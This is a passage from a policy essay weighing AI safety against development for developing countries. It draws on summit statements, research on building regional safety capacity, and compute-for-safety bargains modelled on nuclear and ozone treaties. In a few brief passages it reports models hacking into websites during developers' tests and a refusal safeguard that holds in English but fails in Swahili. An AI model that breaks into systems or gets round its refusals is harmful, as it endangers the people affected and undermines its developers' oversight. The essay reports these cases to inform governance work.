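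A month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues rejected the choice between safety and development as governments present it. They argued that large technology companies can benefit from either.

Those who would put development first object to the safety summits' reliance on voluntary promises. The commitments that companies made at Seoul are not binding, and governments that celebrate them can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. The formal texts also focus on a narrow set of future risks from the most advanced systems, and cover labour, competition and children's online safety much less. A company may find it easier to promise to test whether its models could help someone make bioweapons than to face a competition regulator.

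They are just as sceptical of "AI for development". They argue that governments in the "Global South" are promoting their populations to foreign companies as a large source of customers and data, in the hope of attracting investment. Workers in these countries already moderate content and label data for AI companies, and the countries supply minerals, land, energy and water. The summit's theme of "democratisation" could challenge the companies' hold on compute and data, or it could shrink to what the essay calls a more benign "access" mandate, which would provide more compute and a language model for everyone.

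Deshmukh and colleagues take most of their examples from India. OpenAI's programme there gives educators access to AI, Anthropic promotes adoption in farming and education and makes its models available in Indian languages, and Google uses India to test and fine-tune models. They conclude that such strategies make India a place where other people's models are adapted but not controlled, and they ask whether Indian start-ups that build on these models will be more than "barnacles on the hull" of the large companies. Work on local languages may support independent alternatives or just bring more customers to the dominant products.

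The essay's most useful evidence comes from payments. India built UPI, an open public protocol that any company could use, to offer an alternative to the big technology firms, but two foreign-owned services, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, now dominate it. Those apps also let people make digital payments, however. An assessment of AI access would need to weigh both the benefit and the dependence, and the essay concentrates on the dependence. A clinic that relies on a foreign model may still serve its patients better than a clinic with no model, at least until the price goes up or the company withdraws the service.

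Developing countries can also become dependent on other developing countries. India exports software platforms to some of them, so a poor country that avoids American suppliers may come to rely on Indian ones.

Officials who want more capacity-building share some of these worries. Mottley said AI must not become a means for a handful of companies to profit from personal data. In a conversation with her in Bridgetown, Guterres said power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", dpa-AFX reported. These officials differ from the AI Now critics over the remedy. Guterres asks companies to help pay for capacity, while Deshmukh and colleagues want enforceable regulation and doubt that civil society groups should spend time on the summits.

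The critique raises practical questions for someone assessing a grant. In the case of the hypothetical university lab from the start, who owns the recordings of local speech that its students collect? Can the lab move its work to another cloud provider without starting again? Will its model keep running if the developer changes its terms? An open-weight model helps with the last question because the lab can keep its own copy, but the lab still needs access to chips to run it. According to Xinhua, participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries access to shared regional pools of graphics processors. A publicly controlled pool would make a lab less dependent on any one cloud company, but it would not change who makes the processors.

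### Whether markets would spread AI without aid

An economist might object that developing countries do not need a special effort because companies will bring AI to them anyway. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Guterres, who told the Geneva meeting that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. Such rapid spread is hard to reconcile with the fear that AI, like penicillin, will take decades to reach villages. Private money is also plentiful. Research ICT Africa reports that investors pledged more than $200 billion at the New Delhi summit, and Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure worldwide approached half a trillion dollars in 2025. He called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

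Supporters reply that the total is a poor measure of who is reached. *UN chief urges inclusive global governance for AI* (Berker, 2026) reports that Guterres told a conference in Shanghai, eleven days after the Dialogue opened, that a third of humanity is still offline. India can attract every large AI company because it has more than a billion potential customers, an advantage that small island states and poor landlocked countries lack. Research ICT Africa plans to study whether the money pledged in New Delhi serves the public interest and local infrastructure or only "extractive frontier models".

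A second reply is that companies have good reason to offer a chatbot to anyone with a phone, but much less reason to train regulators who might ban it or to record a language with few paying speakers. The Advisory Body argued more broadly that governments could not leave AI "to the whims of markets alone", because its effects cross borders and the people who make decisions about it are not accountable for those effects.

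The objection defeats much of the case as politicians usually make it. Aid that pays for ordinary access to popular AI tools may well buy what companies would have provided anyway. The case is stronger for aid that funds regulators, public data sets and connectivity in places that are unprofitable to serve. Politicians who warn at summits about missing the AI age don't clearly distinguish these uses from the rest.

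### Whether severe harms hit poor countries hardest

The other objection is that frontier safety should come first precisely because poor countries deserve priority. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid or spread a disease, a country with few doctors and little money in reserve would probably suffer more than a rich one and recover more slowly. TechCentral.ie reported that Guterres said at Bridgetown that many countries lack the expertise and resources to assess AI systems or protect their citizens from harm. Low-income countries have only a handful of incident response teams, according to Head Topics.

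Leaders of developing countries do seem to take these risks more seriously than they used to. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, up from nearly 50 a year earlier. Those 135 must include developing countries. Gill also connected the Bridgetown summit with rising concern about models that had hacked into websites. However, some of the speeches may have mentioned AI for its benefits, and the governments that wrote to the organisers of the Geneva Dialogue earlier in 2026 still ranked capacity-building first.

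One argument for putting development first is that less advanced models can also cause severe harm. Gill told Goldberg that risks "do not arise only at the frontier" and can appear wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context. An older model could cause deaths by wrongly denying food aid to a district, even if it remained under human control. But this does not make frontier models less dangerous, and a poor country could face both risks.

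What a government should put first depends on what it can do. A health ministry with three AI specialists cannot make a developer in California test its models, and sending one specialist to a summit on loss of control would occupy a third of its expertise. That specialist could instead check the diagnostic software the ministry is about to buy. The ministry can therefore be right to put development first even if frontier risk is the larger danger to its people, because other governments are the ones that can reduce that risk. This reasoning does not apply to the American, Chinese and British governments, which have the authority or the expertise to work on frontier models and can afford to fund clinics as well.

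## The case that safety capacity is part of development

Some researchers argue that a poor country that pays for safety capacity will also benefit more from AI, so its government does not have to choose between safety and growth. For example, a specialist who checks diagnostic software before a health ministry buys it is doing both safety work and development work.

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call that choice a "false dichotomy" in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, an extended abstract of about one page. Wiaterek co-founded the Centre for AI Security and Access, and Perlo works for CeSIA, the French group that criticised the Paris declaration. They write that investing in safety and security now could bring "perhaps exponential" growth in extreme scenarios, but they give no estimates of their own.

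Proponents expect safety capacity to help development in three ways: people adopt systems they trust, trained staff and agencies prepare a country to build an AI industry, and local safety priorities give a government more control over imported technology. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings Institution essay by Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), adds historical cases.

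### Trust and adoption

Wiaterek and colleagues use M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by phone, as their example for trust. They say its institutional backing and strong security reassured users, who then adopted it widely. By the same reasoning, local testing of AI would catch failures early, so people would have fewer bad experiences and more of them would keep using the tools. Mathias Cormann of the OECD similarly said in New Delhi that without public trust even the most powerful AI tools would struggle to win broad adoption, according to Digital Watch.

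M-PESA is weak evidence for this because Kenyans had other reasons to use it. It belonged to the country's largest mobile operator and gave people a cheap way to send money home. More awkwardly for the argument, the essay says that public trust in AI is already high in developing countries and attributes this to AI's tangible benefits. If that is right, people came to trust AI because they found it useful, before most of their governments could test it, and safety spending would have little distrust to overcome.

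Testers may be most useful where people trust AI too much. A patient who believes whatever a chatbot tells her needs a regulator who can withdraw a bad chatbot. Withdrawing it would protect her but reduce adoption, at least at first.

### Staff and agencies

Wiaterek and colleagues support the claim about industry with examples from nuclear power. They present the Philippines' Bataan plant, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as a case of ignoring local risks such as limited engineering capacity and environmental hazards. They contrast it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which includes safety standards as part of its help with training and infrastructure. A similar program for AI might train engineers to test models for a regulator, and some of those engineers could later build products for local companies.

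Good safety engineers might have saved the Philippines money, perhaps by advising against the plant. That is a strong reason to employ them before a large purchase, but it does not show that they help an industry grow. Nuclear power also differs from AI in that nobody can run a reactor without trained operators and government permission, whereas a start-up in Accra can rent a foreign model in minutes whether or not Ghana has an AI regulator.

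The overlap in skills is the more convincing part of the case. Someone who can measure how often a model misreads a chest scan can do it for a regulator or for the company that makes the tool. This also means companies can hire away the regulator's staff.

### Control over imported technology

The third case is India's digital public infrastructure, the shared public systems on which companies and agencies build services such as payments. Wiaterek and colleagues say India has used its 2023 G20 presidency and a UN set of safeguards to promote a model that includes safety from the outset. They hope developing countries can gain similar influence over AI. Yet foreign-owned apps dominate India's UPI payment system, so safeguards in the design did not give India control of the market.

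Purchasing rules are a more direct way to gain control. A health ministry can refuse to buy any tool that its own staff have not tested in local languages, and a vendor that wants the contract will have to cooperate. This works best for large customers. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, illustrated the problem for small ones with an example from aviation. Airlines face difficulties if every country sets a different wait between an A380's takeoff and the next departure. If fifty-four African countries each demanded their own AI tests, vendors might skip the smaller ones. The argument about control therefore mainly supports countries setting requirements together.

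### The evidence on adoption and growth

Safety spending can raise growth only if it produces competent testers, the testers find failures that matter, users adopt more AI as a result, and the AI they adopt raises incomes. Wiaterek and Perlo cite studies of trust in mobile banking and financial technology, which are relevant to why people adopt a service. Neither they nor their Brookings co-author measures the effect of safety spending on adoption or growth.

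The Brookings essay relies more on losses that safety might prevent. It cites a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 government agencies in Costa Rica, which cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. It also says that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021. Those two numbers cannot both be right, because they imply that Africa's whole economy was worth about $41 billion. That is less than a third of Kenya's GDP alone, which Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, put at about $130 billion. The Costa Rican figure shows how badly a digital failure can hurt a small economy. But the essay presents both examples as existing cybercrime that AI could make worse, and ordinary measures such as backups might prevent much of the damage.

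Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026, and rated each government's emphasis on development and on safety. Every strategy scored high on development. On safety, they rated Nigeria and Morocco high, and Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania low. They conclude that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial".

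These ratings describe what governments wrote and said, so they cannot show whether safety capacity helps countries adopt AI or benefit from it. Testing that would require checking whether countries with stronger safety capacity later adopted more AI or gained more from it. Even then, wealth could explain the link, because richer countries would probably have stronger safety capacity and also do better with AI for other reasons.

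Iluobe and Selvan also consider the opposing view that safety is a "luxury good", which governments sensibly postpone until they have met basic needs. They reply that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, and that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. This shows that waiting does harm, but governments still face a trade-off, since a health ministry that hires an AI tester cannot spend the same salary on a nurse.

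It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a government already buying AI should usually spend part of the money on checking it. Suppose a ministry plans to spend $5 million on a diagnostic tool that has a 5% chance of not working on local patients. A test that reliably detected this would save $250,000 on average, so it would be worth buying for $100,000. This calculation does not show whether the ministry should buy AI in the first place.

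### Strategies and regional bodies

Wiaterek and Perlo want developing countries to give safety a much larger place in their national AI strategies, with particular attention to harms from false information. This would be easy to do but might have little effect. Iluobe and Selvan rated safety medium to high in Ethiopia's strategy but low in its leaders' speeches, which suggests that a strategy can contain a lot of safety language without safety becoming a political priority.

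Few poor countries could staff a full safety institute, so several writers propose pooling experts across a region. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) propose doing this through the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. The Council would first bring together a working group of existing African experts to agree on a common position and represent the region abroad. A permanent task force would then check deployed models and study how risks appear in particular countries. Plans for national AI governance often span a year or two, and Wiaterek et al. think a regional team could start sooner.

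Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, instead proposes a regional institute under the African Union that would build on the Union's existing data policy and AI strategy. Southeast Asian governments have already set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network during Malaysia's 2025 chairmanship.

Pooling makes sense for testing, since a method for checking a Swahili chatbot is useful in both Kenya and Tanzania. It helps less with enforcement, because a regional team cannot fine a company or ban a product unless governments give it that power. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo expected the Africa AI Council to avoid heavy regulation because its main purpose is economic.

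### Research on local problems

Wiaterek and Perlo suggest that researchers in developing countries measure how AI affects informal workers, design tests that suit local cultures and check models in local languages, rather than copy the work of existing safety institutes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) proposes a related review, led by developing countries, of the harms and benefits that appear once AI systems are in use.

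Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, at the New Delhi summit. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab is a founding partner, said many developing countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). She argued that civil society groups work close enough to users to see risks that laboratory tests miss. The network aims to collect independent evidence on those risks, develop oversight that fits local conditions and bring the results to international forums.

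Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- tests of how well models perform in several languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in an incident database;
- guidance on public procurement;
- better evaluation methods, including for effects on labour markets;
- evaluations of AI tools for health workers.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained at the launch why translation alone is not enough. In some local languages, the phrase for "waters have broken" literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss that a woman is in labour. A tester who speaks the language could quickly find that fault.

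Several such efforts began at about the same time, and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, another founding partner, asked the networks to coordinate rather than compete. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* presents the hub, another such effort, as a centre for African-led research.

### Safeguards before large-scale deployment

Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, told a New Delhi session that the Bank's client countries should design safety into their AI systems from the start. Ireri and colleagues report that in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Such tools are likely to be easier to change before clinics have organised their work around them.

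Kim admitted a difficulty with his advice, since nobody can fully predict new kinds of attack and a country with little expertise is especially badly placed to try. He therefore wanted developing countries to learn from advanced economies and companies, a collaboration he called "the only way". They could learn, for example, from "red teams", specialists who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses.

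This fits poorly with the hope that safety capacity will make countries more independent. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo want Africa to rely less on foreign expertise, while Kim wants developing countries to learn safety from the companies whose products they buy. Both could be right at different stages, if foreign specialists train local testers and then leave. But a vendor has little reason to teach a customer how to find faults in its product. Amir Banifatemi, responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, said at the network's launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

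### Two meanings of safety

The most serious objection is that "safety" means two different things. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). A health chatbot that gives correct advice in Swahili is safe in another sense. Testing the chatbot may save patients' lives, but it does not make a laboratory in California less likely to lose control of a model.

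Many people who make the false-choice argument define safety broadly enough to include development. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) defines safety as a field concerned with security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for developing countries safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. Safety in this broad sense helps development almost by definition, but it does not follow that money for development helps to control frontier models.

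Orembo separates "model risks", such as deception or help with biological weapons, from "deployment risks", which arise when institutions put a system to use. For example, an automated welfare system that offers no way to appeal can harm people even if its model has passed every frontier safety test. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" safety, which covers problems such as disinformation and bias, from "structural" safety, which covers concentrated power and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals. They found that African governments discuss proximate safety almost exclusively. A donor who funds safety capacity as these governments describe it should therefore expect better protection for local users, but should not count the grant as work on loss of control.

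The best reply comes from Ireri and colleagues, who asked whether African conditions could produce their own kinds of misalignment, meaning cases where a model does not do what people intended. They concluded that this was unlikely, because developers everywhere train models with similar mathematical methods and the same basic designs. But the data and the conditions of use differ in Africa, and an unfamiliar setting can reveal an existing fault. For example, a model may seem to have learned never to help make a poison when it has learned only to refuse such requests in English. A tester who asks in Swahili could expose this fault, and fixing it would protect users in every country.

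This reply is persuasive for models that outsiders can use, although Ireri and colleagues argue from theory and report no experiments of their own. It does not apply to failures inside a company. The break-ins disclosed in July 2026 happened during the developers' own tests, which a researcher in Nairobi would have had no access to.

Ireri and colleagues also show that the two kinds of safety overlap when a frontier model causes a disaster in a small economy. Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophic or severe economic harm as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kenya could lose a whole year's output, about $130 billion, without reaching that level. Ireri and colleagues would set the threshold at 5% of a country's GDP, which is about $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, and would count only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. By that definition, testing how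 a frontier model behaves in a fragile power grid or hospital system is frontier safety work, and a local team is well placed to do it.

The tests need not cost much. Ireri and colleagues say that a project using 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) could cost $6,000 a month. At the minimum price they quote, $10 per million tokens, it would cost $500. Finding people who know both the language and clinical work may be harder than funding the tests.

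## Whether compute and training can be exchanged for safety commitments

A donor could pay for those tests, or for our university lab, and ask for nothing in return. People who take the fourth position would rather see developing countries receive models, compute or training in return for their governments accepting safety duties. Two papers discuss such an exchange in detail. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a single agreement loosely inspired by nuclear arms control. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) surveys many ways of sharing AI's benefits and treats an exchange for safety commitments as one possible use of them.

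### The terms of the bargain

In O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its democratic allies would make the offer. He writes that they account for more than 90% of the value of the advanced chip supply chain, so they can also shut others out. Members that expect to gain the most from frontier AI would have to contribute. Developing countries could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash.

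In return, every member would regulate the frontier models that companies develop or deploy on its territory, using common standards aimed only at global catastrophes. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. Members would also help keep high-risk models, and the chips needed to build them, away from countries that do not join. For a country with no frontier developer, the rule on deployment would matter most, because its government would have to keep unapproved models out of its hospitals and banks.

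O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so each member would write the standards into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members to check compliance. Members would also review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do to enforce its rules against money laundering, and the most powerful would use their intelligence services. A government that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

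Dennis and colleagues leave more of this open, partly because they have several kinds of sharing in mind.

| | O'Keefe | Dennis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who offers | The United States and its democratic allies | Governments of countries with frontier developers, companies or international bodies |
| What recipients get | A choice of model access, computing capacity, training or cash | Resources for building AI, access to finished models, or a share of the proceeds |
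| What recipients accept | Regulation of frontier models, and controls on trade with non-members | Participation in safety agreements, possibly with audits and reporting |
| How others check | Inspections, peer review and national intelligence | Audits, checks on cloud workloads, and perhaps controls built into chips |
| What follows a breach | Expulsion and loss of hardware and software | Providers can reduce or withdraw cloud access |

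The form of the aid largely determines how much leverage the donor keeps. Suppose a donor promises a lab $1 million of cloud credits a year for ten years, and the host government breaks its commitments at the end of the second year. The country could lose the remaining $8 million of credits. If the donor had instead shipped $10 million of chips at the start, the country would lose little more than the donor's help with repairs. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the shared chips or model weights.

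Withdrawing credits is an imperfect penalty, however, because the doctoral students would lose them while the ministry that broke the promise might lose nothing directly. An aid agency that wants the lab to succeed may also be reluctant to impose the penalty.

Recipients also have to trust the donors. Dennis and colleagues warn that a frontier state could withdraw benefits a country had come to rely on, leaving it worse off than before. They also describe conditions that would serve the provider's interests more than safety, such as a ban on building competing models or a duty to use only the provider's cloud. Recipients have reason to doubt donors' promises, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

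A treaty's wording can also make the exchange uneven. The draft articles in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would commit governments to report evidence of dangerous AI development, but only to "collaborate in good-faith" towards effective measures for sharing benefits. The duty to report would probably be much easier to enforce than the duty to share.

### The nuclear bargain

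Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear material. They keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and all parties agree to facilitate the exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI commits all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

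The IAEA also runs a technical cooperation programme that trains staff and supplies equipment for nuclear power, cancer treatment, farming and other peaceful uses. This aid is only loosely part of the bargain, because countries qualify by joining the IAEA, not the treaty. Pakistan, for example, has received it without ever signing the treaty.

Suppliers later added stricter conditions. In 1978 the United States began to require that a customer accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting rules, on all its nuclear facilities, including those Americans had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, adopted the same requirement in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, and suppliers can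 stop deliveries.

### Whether nuclear aid helped to spread weapons

If peaceful nuclear assistance helped countries build bombs, an AI bargain might likewise increase the danger it is meant to limit. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The finding was contentious, and Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published a response, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, in the same journal.

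According to Miller, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow linked weapons programmes specifically to technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle in a 2014 study of the IAEA's own aid. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium for reactors and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can also produce material for a bomb.

Miller looked at power reactors instead. He found 28 countries that had a reactor running or under construction but never pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Of the 17 countries he listed as pursuing weapons from 1954 onwards, ten had a nuclear energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five started the energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these five, only Argentina had a working power reactor before it pursued weapons, and scholars debate whether it ever wanted a bomb. Miller also compared countries year by year from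 1954 to 2000 and found that those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme.

The list of 28 makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is. Seven of the countries inherited their reactors at independence, and four never got one working, including the Philippines with its Bataan plant. Because only 17 countries pursued weapons, a statistical test could also miss a moderate effect.

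Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that two political effects counteract this. A country with reactors buys from foreign firms, gives intelligence agencies something to watch and usually accepts inspections, so others are more likely to catch it if it tries to build a bomb. It also has more to lose from sanctions. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Israel, North Korea and Iraq all got a long way towards a bomb in secret without an energy programme as cover.

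Governments had to work to produce these effects. In the 1970s, the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking, or tightening safeguards on, exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

The three findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of help. A cooperation agreement may cover training or research equipment that never leads to a power station. Help with the fuel cycle teaches the steps that matter most for a bomb, while a reactor that runs on imported fuel makes its owner depend on the supplier. The studies are also observational, and a government that already wants a bomb may seek out foreign help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. The sensible lesson for an AI donor is to prefer help that needs continuing supply and to be careful with help that would let a recipient build a dangerous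 system alone.

### The ozone fund

The ozone agreement is a closer match for a bargain between rich and poor countries, because rich countries paid for poor countries to comply. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India stayed out at first. Their huge populations would soon be buying refrigerators, which then ran on CFCs, and this could have undone cuts elsewhere.

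In London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and allowed for another $80 million if more developing countries joined, mainly with China and India in mind. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

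The timing suggests the money mattered, but governments had other reasons to join. The parties had agreed to stop trading controlled chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so staying out became more costly as membership grew. Rich countries also had to make their own cuts first.

Compliance was also relatively easy to check. Officials can visit a factory that the fund has paid to convert, and scientists can measure the banned gases in the air. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

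### Where AI differs

A donor cannot take back software that a recipient has copied. Dennis and colleagues say that some forms of access make it practically impossible to recall a widely distributed capability if someone finds a safety problem. They suggest "structured access", in which people use a model through the developer's servers and never hold its weights. The donor then keeps its leverage, as a reactor supplier does when the recipient has to import fuel.

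But anyone can already download capable open-weight models, so a donor that cuts off access takes away only the advantage of its best model over the best open-weight one. That advantage may be large for some work but negligible for a lab that needs to transcribe Hausa.

Subsidised access would have some value in low-income countries, where Dennis and colleagues estimate that a $20 monthly ChatGPT Plus subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in January 2025. They also note that prices for a given level of capability are falling quickly and that markets may spread the benefits without subsidies. If so, governments would have little reason to accept safety commitments in exchange for access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises a similar doubt about a proposed "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would spread access to advanced models, since poor communities face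 so many obstacles to using AI that other development projects might help them more.

A second difference is that most developing countries have no frontier AI development to give up. Dennis and colleagues report that a single training run may need $1 billion of compute by 2027, so a promise from Malawi not to attempt one would be worth almost nothing. A promise not to develop nuclear weapons was worth more. Research cited by Miller suggests that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build centrifuges to enrich uranium. China and India had even more leverage over the ozone agreement, because they could have wrecked it just by making refrigerators the way everyone else had.

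Sharing could still persuade a few richer states not to join the race to build frontier models. Dennis and colleagues argue that a government might accept a reliable share of the benefits instead of running a risky programme of its own. However, they cite models of competition in which sharing technology draws countries into the race, because a country that was too far behind to compete starts to think it could win. Sharing profits would avoid this problem better than sharing technology, although a government could spend the money on chips.

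The third difference is that frontier states may refuse the limits they ask others to accept. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. O'Keefe concedes that his plan probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and their governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds models for its own security agencies, or protects a national champion, would be much harder to hold to the rules. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers neglect their promise to disarm. Ghana would have the same complaint if it admitted inspectors to its data centres while the United States and China admitted none.

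Recipients may respond to a safety condition by switching to a supplier that doesn't impose it. O'Keefe expects China to make competing offers with fewer conditions, and thinks an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China joined. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise describes rivalry between the United States and China as a significant influence on who receives AI's benefits.

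### What developing countries could offer

Developing countries may have more to offer as buyers, hosts and witnesses than as builders of frontier models. Their most valuable asset is probably access to their markets. A government could allow only models that independent testers have checked, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. Macron's proposal at Bridgetown to make market access depend on agreed security principles would need governments willing to enforce such a rule.

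This reverses the usual bargain, because the developer in California would carry the main duty and Nigeria or Indonesia would be compensated for helping to enforce it. São Tomé could add little on its own, though a group of small countries might add more. The rule would also delay access to useful models for these countries' own citizens. A hospital, for example, would have to wait until testers had approved a model. Compute or training would be reasonable compensation for that delay.

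Incident reporting is a more modest commitment. The UN's AI Advisory Body wanted governments to voluntarily share significant incidents that stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity. A donor could require this reporting and pay for the response team that makes it possible. The aid and the commitment would then support each other, unlike in a deal that trades chips for a UN vote.

Incident reporting is hard to check because outsiders may not know about an incident that a ministry keeps quiet. If a donor cuts aid after reading an embarrassing report, it will receive fewer reports. Aid should therefore depend on whether the team investigates and reports incidents, not on how many occur.

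Hosting conditions would matter for countries with cheap power and large data centres. A host government could require operators to identify their biggest customers and admit inspectors. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers classify workloads to verify that nobody is using shared compute to train a high-risk model. Controls built into chips are further off and need much more research.

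Poor countries may struggle to qualify for this kind of deal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a handful of countries can decide who receives compute, and that policymakers might reasonably prefer to keep it in countries with strong state capacity to prevent misuse or diversion. A donor that followed this reasoning would have to train the recipient country's regulator before sending chips.

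Hosting rules may also serve purposes other than safety. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the American government to pair data-centre partnerships in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia with security measures, partly to ensure that neither country overtakes the United States in compute. A host should ask whether the rules are meant to prevent a catastrophe or to protect the American lead.

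Dennis and colleagues list diplomatic support and help enforcing export controls among the things frontier states might want in return. They warn that powerful countries could use the arrangement to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Writing down a narrow list of duties in advance and giving recipients a say in the terms would each reduce that risk. O'Keefe wants likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members define what they will share.

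### Whether any programme already attaches safety duties

Governments and companies often keep grant agreements and cloud contracts private, so it is hard to establish whether any current AI programme makes support conditional on safety duties. The General Assembly resolutions, the Paris Call and the New Delhi declaration contain no such condition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many safety initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

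Dennis and colleagues describe conditional access as something governments could introduce. They also describe existing schemes, including American export credits for buyers of AI and an innovation lab that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Nairobi. They don't mention a safety duty for the recipient's government in either case. A private condition could still exist, but on this evidence, exchanging support for state safety duties remains a proposal.

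Suppliers do attach other conditions. AI companies' usage policies forbid certain uses, though these policies bind customers, not governments. The American AI diffusion rule came closer to a bargain between states. It sorted every country into one of three groups, with different rules on buying powerful chips and storing advanced model weights, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). But it was an export control with no offer of aid, and by May 2025 the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect.

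Recent proposals for developing countries either attach safety conditions to something other than compute and training or do not propose an exchange. Experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted the New Delhi signatories to commit to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licences, with safety standards included from the start. They also suggested a public hub that would offer compute credits and train government teams. A responsible licence sets terms for the model's users but does not oblige a ministry to report incidents or inspect a data centre.

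*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks to address the shortage of public money in developing countries. It also proposes "controlled" flows of compute, algorithms and data to narrow the digital divide. Both proposals are closer to ordinary aid than to an exchange for safety commitments.

A donor could try the exchange on a small scale without waiting for a treaty. It might fund a national incident response team for three years, on condition that the team investigates serious AI failures and sends anonymised reports to a common database. If the team did not send the reports, the donor could decline to renew the grant.

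## How the summits divided their attention between 2023 and 2026

No summit declaration contains an exchange of that kind, but several cover both safety and development. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticised the Paris summit in a RUSI commentary, fears that combining the two subjects at a summit weakens both. If he is right, the passages on severe risk should have shrunk as those on development grew.

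The official texts of the five summits from Bletchley to Bridgetown give a rough indication of how the summits divided their attention. They record what governments were willing to sign, which may differ from what delegates discussed.

| Summit | Severe risk | Capacity-building | Who signed | Money or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
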